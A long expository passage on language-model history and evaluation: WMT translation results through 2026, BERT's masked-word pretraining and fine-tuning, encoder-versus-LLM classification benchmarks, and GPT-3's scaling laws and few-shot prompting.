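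A user could not direct the model with a prompt, because it processed all input as text to translate. If someone typed "Summarise this article" into the English–German model, it would attempt to translate that instruction into German.

### Dedicated translation systems against general LLMs

WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, has run its contest since 2006, and the results show how models with general pretraining perform on translation, the transformer's original task. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected the other 24 from LLMs and online translation services. Most participants used LLMs, usually after fine-tuning them. Professional annotators marked the errors in most of the translations and scored each passage from 0 to 100.

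Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM from Google, came top in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations reached the winning group, whose scores were too close to the best to separate, in only 6 of 15 pairs. Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, notes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the LLMs on every task.

These results depended on human judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model built for translation, came first in all but one language pair on automatic metrics, yet the annotators placed it well below the top systems. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that a system that generates several translations and uses an automatic metric to pick one can score highly on similar metrics without translating better. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in the "constrained"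 category for models with openly available parameters.

WMT changed the task in 2026. The test covered 23 translation directions, and each text came with instructions, such as a glossary to follow, a formal or informal tone, or a data format to preserve (WMT, 2026). Systems lost points for ignoring them. This made the contest harder for any model that, like the 2017 transformer, accepts only a sentence to translate.

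The organisers released about 102,000 human ratings of 48 systems. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), one of the participating teams, used them in *In the Blind* to compute their own unofficial ranking for 16 of the language pairs. Human translation from scratch came first. The six strongest participating systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen, GPT-5.5 and UvA-MT.

The human lead is uncertain because only 6 of the 16 pairs had human translations and different systems were scored on different passages. The team's entry scored 5.7 points below the from-scratch translations on the passages they shared, and an average of 5.9 points below the six strongest systems across all 16 pairs. The best machines and the human translators were therefore probably close in quality.

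Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft ranked eighth when the team averaged over passages and second when it averaged over documents. Averaging over documents gives speech more weight, because a spoken document counts as one passage while a software document can contain up to 37.

The human advantage is also clearest in speech. Human translators scored 83.4 on spoken passages and 83.8 on the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on documents that contained only text, but 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots. The annotators judged spoken documents against the original video, but participants received transcripts with speech recognition errors.

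Other evaluations rank human translations lower. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which used an LLM as the judge, human translations written without a machine draft ranked in the middle. One explanation it offers is that such a judge penalises their freer wording. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that machines now surpass the human reference on accuracy, but stresses that preserving meaning is only one part of good translation.

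### How general and specialised systems compete

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses general LLMs without any training for translation. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text and then improved the result seven times. Gemini then compared the candidates in pairs, reading each pair in both orders, and the translation with the most wins became the entry. In a test on 198 English–Chinese texts, Gemini's rankings had a correlation of 0.22 with human scores, compared with 0.05 for the best automatic metric. Both correlations are low, but the translations were all fairly good and hard to tell apart.

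TRIVE and Wayfinder are agent systems that combine and check translations. Lumen is the only system in the top six that represents specialised training. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to translate according to instructions. Lumen is still an LLM, as are most specialised systems that now do well.

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes such training in detail for Cohere's model of the same name. The developers started from Command A+, a general LLM with 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active at a time. After a first round of fine-tuning, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without major errors, so the developers kept only the difficult ones. They then fine-tuned it again, trained it to prefer corrected translations over its own flawed drafts, and applied reinforcement learning with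 an LLM's scores as the reward. Average quality on the 2025 test rose from 71.3 after the first round to 80.1 after the preference training. Reinforcement learning left it at 80.0, because the LLM judge was weak in some less common languages, and a short repair stage raised it to 81.8.

The developers compared the result with commercial services and with the original Command A+:

| System | LLM judge, WMT 2026 texts | Automatic metric, WMT 2024 texts | Following a glossary |
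|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 81.8 | 47.8 |
| Command A+ | 76.5 | 81.0 | 68.7 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 | 38.1 |

The developers ran these tests themselves, and the paper discloses that Kocmi also organises the WMT contest. The four systems score almost the same on the automatic metric. Kanojia and colleagues found that this type of metric, xCOMET, was the worst of three at reproducing human rankings. DeepL is close behind on the LLM judge's score and did better than North Small Translate on long documents. The largest gap is in following a glossary, which depends on the instructions that come with the text. North Small Translate also skips the long reasoning that many LLMs do before answering, which makes it cheaper to run.

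Smaller specialised models have a mixed record. *In the Blind* describes a reference set built by picking the best of 26 machine translations for each document, mainly with automatic metrics. The translations picked from GPT-5.5 or Gemini were within about two points of the six strongest systems, while those from five open models with at most 32 billion parameters were 14 to 17 points behind. Three of the five were built for translation, including Google's TranslateGemma. The comparison includes only outputs that the metrics favoured, so it does not measure these models' average quality. However, *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that Google's open Gemma 3 models, after further training in 46 languages, beat TranslateGemma and compete with Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro.

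Languages with little written text leave the most room for specialised systems. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes LLMs fine-tuned for Belarusian, work on adapting LLMs to Ligurian and Ladin (two minority languages of Italy), and a Northern Sámi system built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. The ranking by Kanojia and colleagues does not cover Ligurian, Ladin or Northern Sámi. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for such a ranking in these languages. When the team selected translations with two automatic metrics alone, 63 of the 198 "Belarusian" documents were in Ukrainian or Russian.

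## BERT: pretrained on text, then fine-tuned for each task

BERT, which Google published in October 2018, is the most disputed example of a large language model. Its developers trained the encoder half of the transformer to fill in missing words in text from books and Wikipedia. For each task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, they then trained a separate copy a little further on labelled examples. BERT has the general pretraining that the 2017 translation models lacked, but it is poorly suited to writing text and was not designed to follow prompts.

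### Predicting hidden words

A model that predicts the next word can use only the words before it. This limit is unavoidable when the model is writing, but it is a handicap when labelling a text that is already complete. In "The bank raised its interest rates", the words that show what "bank" means come after it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out to train a network in which every layer uses the words on both sides.

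Letting a next-word model look ahead does not work, because its input then includes the word it has to predict. The word has to be removed from the input, because if it were hidden only from its own position, its neighbours would take in information about it in the first layer and pass that information back in the second.

To pretrain BERT, a program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, which is about 77 tokens in a text of 512, the longest BERT can read. The program replaces about 61 of them with a special mask token, [MASK], and about 8 with random tokens, and leaves the other 8 unchanged. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", BERT usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", but occasionally receives the original sentence or one with a random word, such as "my dog is apple". In every case, BERT has to predict the original word, "hairy".

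Training uses some random and unchanged tokens because ordinary text contains no mask tokens, and the network has to produce useful vectors for ordinary text too. They made little difference. After fine-tuning, a version that always used the mask token scored 84.3% on a test of logical inference, against 84.2% for the mixed version. It did slightly worse, 94.0 against 94.9, when the developers froze BERT's parameters and used its vectors to find names in text.

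At each chosen position, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary of 30,000. Training lowers the average cross-entropy over the set *M* of chosen positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \log P(w_i \mid \text{altered text})$$

If BERT gives "hairy" a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is 3.0. If it gives 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The other 85% of the tokens contribute nothing to the loss, so masked training needs slightly more steps than next-word training, which computes a loss at every token.

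BERT had a second training task, next-sentence prediction. Each input contained two passages, and half the time the second followed the first in the source. BERT had to predict whether it did. For example, "The man went to the store" might come with "he bought a gallon of milk" or with "penguins are flightless birds". BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on this task. The developers added the losses from the two training tasks together.

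### One film review, from input to label

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the review is "a gripping film". A program puts a classification token before the text and a separator token after it, and BERT turns each of the five tokens into a vector. In the smaller of BERT's two versions, these vectors have 768 entries and pass through 12 layers of self-attention, each of which updates every vector using all the others. The classifier receives only the final vector of the classification token, *C*.

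The classifier is a table *W* with one row of weights for each label. Multiplying *C* by each row gives a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{label}) = \text{softmax}(CW^T)$$

With vectors of three entries instead of 768, *C* might be (1, 2, −1). The weights here are invented.

| Label | Weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.924 |
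| negative | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.076 |

The output is "positive". No step of this writes any text.

Before fine-tuning, *W* holds random numbers, and Devlin and colleagues note that *C* is not yet a meaningful summary of a sentence. Fine-tuning corrects both by adjusting all of BERT's parameters as well as the classifier's. The loss for the example review is 0.08 if a person labelled it positive and 2.58 if they labelled it negative, and training would change the parameters much more in the second case. For two labels, the classifier adds only 1,536 (2 × 768) parameters to BERT's 110 million.

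Other tasks need a different last step. For questions about a passage, the developers trained two vectors, one to score each word as the possible start of the answer and one to score it as the possible end. BERT can therefore answer only with a stretch of text from the passage.

### Size, data and results in 2018

BERT came in a base version with 110 million parameters and a large version with 340 million. It was trained on 3.3 billion words, 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and the rest from a collection of books, and went through the full text about 40 times.

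Devlin and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on eleven tasks and set a new record on each. Several of these tasks belong to GLUE, a set of English tests that includes film-review sentiment, paraphrase and logical inference. In the SQuAD tests, the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages, and its score depends on how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. In SWAG, it chooses the most plausible continuation of a sentence.

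| Test | Best earlier system | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, official average | 72.8 | 80.5 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with unanswerable questions | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 |

The best earlier system on GLUE was GPT, which OpenAI had published a few months before. It used a decoder trained to predict the next word, and BERT's developers made their base version the same size so the two could be compared. BERT had four times as much training text, so the leaderboard scores do not isolate the effect of reading in both directions. The developers came closer to isolating it by training the same network on the same data in two ways, once to predict the next word and once to predict masked words, both without next-sentence prediction. The masked version scored 87.9 to the next-word version's 77.8 on SQuAD, 86.5 to 77.5 on paraphrases,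 and 92.6 to 92.1 on film reviews. Context from both sides helped most when the task was to find something in a passage or compare two sentences.

### What pretraining saved

The large version of BERT took four days to pretrain on 16 of Google's Cloud TPU machines, or 1,536 machine-hours. Fine-tuning took at most one hour on one machine. Google published the pretrained model, so other people only had to fine-tune it. They also no longer had to design a network for each task, which had been normal even for systems that used pretrained word vectors.

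Pretraining also reduced the need for labelled examples. One of GLUE's inference tasks has only 2,500, far too few to teach a 340-million-parameter network both English and the task. BERT scored 70.1 on it, against 61.7 for the best system before GPT. On film-review sentiment, which had 67,000 examples, the score rose only from 93.2 to 94.9. Devlin and colleagues did not train BERT's network from scratch on each task, so these gains measure pretraining's contribution only indirectly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that fine-tuning such a model usually requires a few thousand examples.

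An LLM that follows prompts needs no labelled examples at all, which raises the question of whether fine-tuned encoders are still worth the trouble.

### Four English datasets

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa (BERT with longer training) and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets. GPT-4o and Claude received the list of labels in a prompt, either alone (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples (few-shot).

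The measure is macro-F1. Of the texts given a label, precision is the share that should have it. Of the texts that should have the label, recall is the share that were given it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | Best encoder | Best LLM | Cost per million texts, encoder and LLM |
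|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | RoBERTa, 94.8 | Claude, few-shot, 96.5 | $33 and $2,120 |
| SST-2, phrases from film reviews | 2 | 47,144 | BERT, 94.4 | Claude, few-shot, 94.4 | $8 and $600 |
| AG News, topics | 4 | 120,000 | RoBERTa, 94.6 | Claude, zero-shot, 91.4 | $10 and $441 |
| DBPedia, types of entity | 14 | 560,000 | BERT, 99.4 | Claude, zero-shot, 98.8 | $11 and $752 |

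BERT scored close to RoBERTa, with 93.4 on IMDB and 94.4 on AG News. Few-shot examples raised Claude's SST-2 score by 2.6 points but slightly lowered its scores on AG News and DBPedia, and they made every request more expensive.

The encoders are consistently much cheaper to run, but this comparison leaves out the cost of labelling and training. At these prices, an encoder for news topics saves about $430 per million texts. Someone with 10,000 texts to sort and no labelled data would save a few dollars and have to pay for the labels. The paper's abstract gives the encoders an advantage of one to two orders of magnitude in both cost and latency, but the evidence for speed is weaker. On IMDB, GPT-4o had a median response time of 0.34 seconds, compared with 0.48 for BERT and 0.62 for RoBERTa, with both encoders running on ordinary processors.

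The LLMs probably did well on film reviews because "positive" and "negative" mean the same in the dataset as everywhere else. News topics depend more on convention. A story about a phone maker's profits could be labelled business or technology. An encoder learns which label the dataset uses from 120,000 labelled examples, but a prompt that only lists the four label names doesn't give an LLM this information.

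### South Slavic languages

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, compared nine zero-shot LLMs with fine-tuned encoders that were already publicly available, using 14 test sets in Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian, Macedonian and English. They ranked the systems from 1 (best) to 10 on each test set and averaged the ranks. GPT-5 averaged 2.29, GPT-4o 2.36, the fine-tuned encoders 3.21 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.50. The encoders ranked better on the South Slavic test sets (2.82 on average) than on the three English ones (4.67).

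The average hides a split between tasks:

| Task | Labels | Training texts for the encoder | Who labelled them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in parliamentary speeches | 3 | 13,000 | people | most LLMs match or beat the encoder |
| Genre of web pages | 8 | 1,772 | people | encoder beats most LLMs |
| Topic of news articles | 17 | 15,000 | an LLM | encoder beats most LLMs |
| Topic of parliamentary speeches | 22 | about 30,000 | GPT-4o | encoder beats most LLMs |

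Much as in English, LLMs do well on sentiment, and encoders hold up better on topics and genres. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues give a similar reason, that topics and genres depend on a fixed scheme with its own guidelines, which fine-tuning can teach. Their genre results fit this explanation best. The encoder was fine-tuned on fewer than 2,000 hand-labelled examples, in English and Slovenian, and still clearly beat the LLMs in the South Slavic languages. However, those test sets have only 80 texts each, and the annotators left out the difficult cases.

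The explanation fits the topic tasks less well, because the encoders learned those labels from LLMs. The encoder for parliamentary topics is in effect a copy of GPT-4o that takes less computing to run, so it naturally beats weaker LLMs. Valdes Gonzalez's encoders learned from up to 560,000 examples drawn from the same datasets as the test texts. That difference in training data probably explains much of why encoders led the topic results in English but came third on average here.

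LLMs may also have seen some of the test texts in training. Rogers and Luccioni cite evidence that GPT models score higher on old public benchmarks than on new ones. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues kept their test sets private for this reason, except the sentiment sets, which are public. The LLMs did best on those sets. Contamination may have raised the scores, but sentiment is also the easiest task to explain in a prompt, and the study cannot separate the two causes.

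The encoders' practical advantage was speed. When classifying parliamentary speeches by topic, the encoder took 0.02 seconds per speech, most LLMs took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. The paper describes most LLMs as three to seven times slower, but its figures work out to 30 to 70 times. LLMs also sometimes answered with labels that did not exist. A small DeepSeek model did this most often, for 8% of news articles, while most of the others stayed below 1%. A fine-tuned encoder cannot do this because its classifier has outputs only for the real labels.

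### Newer models and closer results

In the autumn of 2026, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues ran a more careful test (*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, 2026). The task was to label social-media posts in five languages as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Across ten datasets, GPT-6 Luna, a general LLM run with its reasoning switched off, averaged a macro-F1 of 70.6 without any labelled examples. An encoder fine-tuned on each dataset averaged 71.7.

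The results again varied widely between datasets. On GoEmotions, the biggest dataset, with 24,802 training texts from Reddit, the encoder scored 77.8 and GPT-6 Luna 56.3. On a German dataset with 1,388 training texts, the encoder scored 71.2 and GPT-6 Luna 85.4. The encoder's advantage tended to grow with the amount of training data, but with only ten datasets the researchers treat this as a hypothesis. When they tested encoders on a dataset other than the one used for fine-tuning, the average fell to 55.3, about 15 points below the LLM's. People who download a ready-made emotion classifier are usually in that situation.

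The same study tested "decision models", a new kind of service that takes a question and a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each. OpenAI's version runs on GPT-6 Luna and scored 70.7, with a median response time of 0.23 seconds instead of 1.1. It always stays within the list of labels, which used to be an advantage of encoders. Requests to either service cost about $20 per million, although the researchers could not verify all the prices. Valdes Gonzalez's encoders cost $5 to $11 per million on the three datasets of shorter texts, so for short texts encoders may now be two to four times cheaper, down from around fifty.

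Results on specialised labels are just as close. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) reports a test with 11 types of inconsistency, in which a fine-tuned encoder with 300 million parameters had an accuracy of 61.9% and GPT-5.4 with a prompt had 61.3%. Without fine-tuning, the encoder's vectors gave only 27.1%, so fine-tuning on labelled examples more than doubled its accuracy.

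Labelled examples also help other kinds of model. In the financial study, an LLM with 27 billion parameters reached 62.9% after fine-tuning, in a single run. *Koa-decision* (2026) describes decoder models that learn to answer with one label token and match or beat encoders on data combining text with images or sound. Comparisons of "encoders" with "LLMs" therefore often compare models that have seen labelled examples with models that have not. Rogers and Luccioni objected to such comparisons in 2024, when a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 84.6 on a set of language tests and few-shot GPT-3, a far larger model, scored 71.8.

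### BERT's successors

Researchers have kept developing encoders, though more slowly than decoders. *BERTomelo* (2026) describes the main successors to BERT. RoBERTa's developers thought BERT had been trained too little, so they trained it more. DeBERTa changed how attention handles the positions of words. ModernBERT, published in 2024, borrowed improvements from decoder models and raised the maximum input length from 512 tokens to 8,192. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, as many as Google's phrase table of 2007 and hundreds of times more than BERT. According to *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), the larger version took 4,076 hours to train on an Nvidia H100, a processor built for training AI models.

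In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) found that this growth has a limit. They trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, testing them along the way. Scores on classification and question answering stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, although the masked-word loss kept falling. When they varied the share of hidden tokens, classification worked best with very few hidden and document search worked best with half hidden. UltraBERT's training therefore mixes texts with 5% and 50% of tokens hidden. Its average on GLUE is 91.0, compared with BERT's 80.5 in 2018, though the two averages may not cover the same tests.

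Developers now use many encoders alongside LLMs. Park and colleagues list three common uses: finding documents for an LLM to read before it answers, filtering pretraining text, and scoring an LLM's answers during reinforcement learning.

### The case for and against counting BERT

Rogers and Luccioni's definition of a large language model includes BERT, because its pretraining text contains more than three times the billion tokens they require and people have reused the model for a very wide range of tasks. They also argue that masked and next-word models are more alike than they seem, since both choose a token from a vocabulary. On this view, a next-word model is a masked model in which the hidden word always comes last.

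BERT is not a language model in the textbook sense, because its predictions do not multiply into a probability for a whole text. Suppose a language has only two equally common texts, "red red" and "blue blue". A next-word model gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second word 1, so each text gets 1/2 and the total is 1. A masked model that hides one word at a time can always infer it from the other, so it gives every word a probability of 1. Each text then also gets 1, and the total is 2 instead of 1. For the same reason, the perplexity of 3.23 that Devlin and colleagues report for the large version of BERT measures how well it fills gaps, and is not comparable with the perplexity of a model that writes text.

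BERT is awkward to use for generating text for a related reason. A program can put a mask token at the end of a text, have BERT fill it in and repeat, but BERT was mostly trained to fill gaps with words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues note that other researchers call a transformer that uses only the words to the left a "decoder" because it can generate text. *NeoMME* (2026) describes Ettin, a project that trained encoders like BERT and decoders of matching size on the same data in the same order. The encoders were better at classification and document search, and the decoders at generation.

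Each of BERT's eleven tasks in 2018 had its own fine-tuned copy of the model, so a copy that labels film reviews cannot answer questions about a passage. The copies share only their pretrained starting point. With GPT-4o or Claude, the same parameters serve every task, and only the prompt changes. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues reserve the name LLM for models of that kind, decoders trained to follow instructions, and call the others "BERT-like".

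An encoder can be prompted to some extent. Park and colleagues gave an encoder with 1.3 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with five worked examples in the prompt, and its accuracy rose as pretraining went on. They compared it with SmolLM2, a decoder with 1.7 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose much more steeply. After both models were trained further on answering such questions, more pretraining still helped the decoder but not the encoder.

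## GPT-3: one model directed by prompts

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, gave "large language model" most of its current meaning. It is a decoder-only transformer with 175 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next token. A user describes a task in the prompt, with or without a few worked examples, and the model continues the text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a large enough model could do without the fine-tuning that BERT needs for each task.

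### Learning many tasks from next-token prediction

OpenAI's first GPT had about 100 million parameters and GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion. For GPT-3 the developers trained eight versions, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, so that they could measure what size alone contributes. Each version learned from 300 billion tokens and had the same training objective, the average cross-entropy over all *n* tokens:

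$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

GPT-3 processes 2,048 tokens at a time, and training corrects its prediction at every position. BERT's training corrected predictions at about 77 positions in a text of 512 tokens.

The training objective does not include any specific task, but some tokens are hard to predict without doing one. If a web page has the words "48 plus 76 is", a model that can add will give the next token a higher probability than one that cannot. If an English paragraph comes before its French version, a model can best predict the French by translating. Ordinary text contains many such passages, so training on varied text rewards many skills at once. GPT-2 provided some evidence for this, because it could translate a little between English and French even though its developers had tried to remove all non-English text from its training data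 and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

One weakness of GPT-3's training is that the loss weights every token equally, so an error on "the" counts as much as an error on a date. Partly for this reason, Brown and colleagues expected pure next-token prediction to reach its limits eventually.

Variety depends on the data, which came from five sources:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
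|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages), filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2, pages linked from Reddit | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The developers trained a classifier to tell curated text from raw web pages, and kept mostly the pages that resembled curated text. They also sampled more often from the sources they thought were better, even though this repeated a little of the text. About 93% of the words in the training data were English.

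### Estimating the training compute

For a transformer that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple formula gives the computation needed for training:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four more. For GPT-3:

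$$6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) = 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, using the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. The formula leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which usually adds less than 10%. By the same method, they estimate 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the large version of BERT. GPT-3 therefore took about 590 times as much computation as that model, and about 14,000 times as much as the large English–German transformer of 2017. For models such as Command A+, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

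### Scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect that this expense would pay off. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the training text or the computation grows. If text is plentiful, the loss for a model with *N* parameters is roughly:

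$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Each doubling of the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 (a perplexity of 10) for 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 (a perplexity of 5) for 175 billion. Making the model 117 times larger thus halves its perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about each token. The formula's constants depend on the vocabulary and the test text. The eight versions of GPT-3 deviated only slightly from the same kind of curve, over a range of computation a hundred times wider than before.

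Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice for GPT-3 and trained it on only 1.7 tokens of text per parameter.

Two years later, researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind found that this was far too little. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and described the loss with a formula that has separate terms for size *N* and data *D*:

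$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and the limited amount of training text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to small models and obtained *E* = 1.35, *A* = 205, *B* = 16,597, *α* = 0.283 and *β* = 0.435. With these values, a model with 300 million parameters and 6 billion training tokens has a loss of 1.35 + 0.82 + 0.93, or about 3.1. Doubling the parameters lowers it to 2.95, doubling the tokens lowers it to 2.85, and doubling both lowers it to 2.71. With unlimited training text, the 300-million-parameter model would still have a loss of 2.17.

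Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a result usually summarised as about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower this rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and measured the loss for shorter runs partway through it, when the rate was still high. This made training on less text look worse than it is.

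DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about as much computation as it had used for Gopher, its earlier 280-billion-parameter model. It tested both models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
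|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Gopher and Chinchilla are the fair comparison because they shared most of their data and design, though they are only one pair of large models, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's training compute would have been enough to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Training a model of GPT-3's actual size well would have required about 4 trillion tokens.

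### What has changed since Chinchilla

The rule of 20 has held up despite much criticism. Other researchers had pointed to its wide margins of error and to disagreements between the three methods behind it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts also differ by up to 15% from those implied by the models' described designs. When they refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, the best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

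A token is an awkward unit for such a rule, however, because vocabularies split text differently. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained 988 models that could group text into longer or shorter pieces. The best ratio was nearly constant when measured in bytes, at about 60 per parameter. That is about 13 tokens per parameter with the Llama 3 vocabulary, which averages 4.57 bytes per token in English, and about 10 with a vocabulary that has multi-word tokens and averages 6.16 bytes. These ratios leave out some parameters, such as the token vectors, so they are not directly comparable with a ratio of 20.

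Developers also often deliberately depart from the best ratio. It minimises the loss for a given training budget, but a company with many users also pays for every answer, and smaller models are cheaper to run. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites work showing that training a smaller model for longer can then be the better choice. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. By the formula above, that took more than twice the computation of GPT-3, although the model is less than a twentieth of the size. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much training a model has had.

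Good text may also run out before computing power does. Qin and colleagues measured how much a repeated token helps training compared with a new one, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Repeated tokens helped less as the model grew and as the text was repeated more often. An earlier rule of thumb held that a model can train on the same text about four times before the benefit fades. Their fit supports this only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and suggests fewer passes for larger ones. Paraphrasing the text with another model helped small models, but the fit predicts little benefit at 7 billion parameters or more. The results for models above 600 million parameters are extrapolations.

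### One task as a prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with prompts that contained no worked examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Doing a new task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

One of their tests was to recover a word after a program had inserted a random space or punctuation mark between its letters. A zero-shot prompt for this task could be:

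```
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

A few-shot prompt puts solved cases before the new one:

```
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
g!a.r d/e n = garden
p.i/c t!u r.e = picture
w/i n!d.o w = window
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

In both cases the right continuation is "succession". GPT-3 answered 8% of these problems correctly with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such strings are rare in ordinary text, so the model probably worked out much of the task from the prompt. But when the words were spelled backwards, it stayed below 1% however many examples it had. Its tokens are mostly whole words or large pieces of words, which makes it hard for the model to work with individual letters.

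Prompts can also replace the classifier that BERT needs. For a multiple-choice question, a program adds each possible answer to the prompt and compares the probabilities GPT-3 gives them. It usually averages these per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. For yes-or-no tasks, the developers used words such as "True" and "False" as the possible answers.

### Test results in 2020

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of language problems. Most of the best earlier systems had been fine-tuned for the specific test.

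| Test | Best earlier system | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 68.0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation about a text | 90.7 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Translation from French to English (BLEU) | 35.0 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Natural Questions, queries typed into Google | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
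| RACE-h, school reading tests | 90.0 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |

GPT-3's results range from new records to scores about half as high as the best fine-tuned system's. Its record for translating French into English is doubtful, because the developers suspected that stronger systems existed. On English to French, GPT-3 scored 32.6 BLEU, compared with 41.8 for the big 2017 transformer, although BLEU scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

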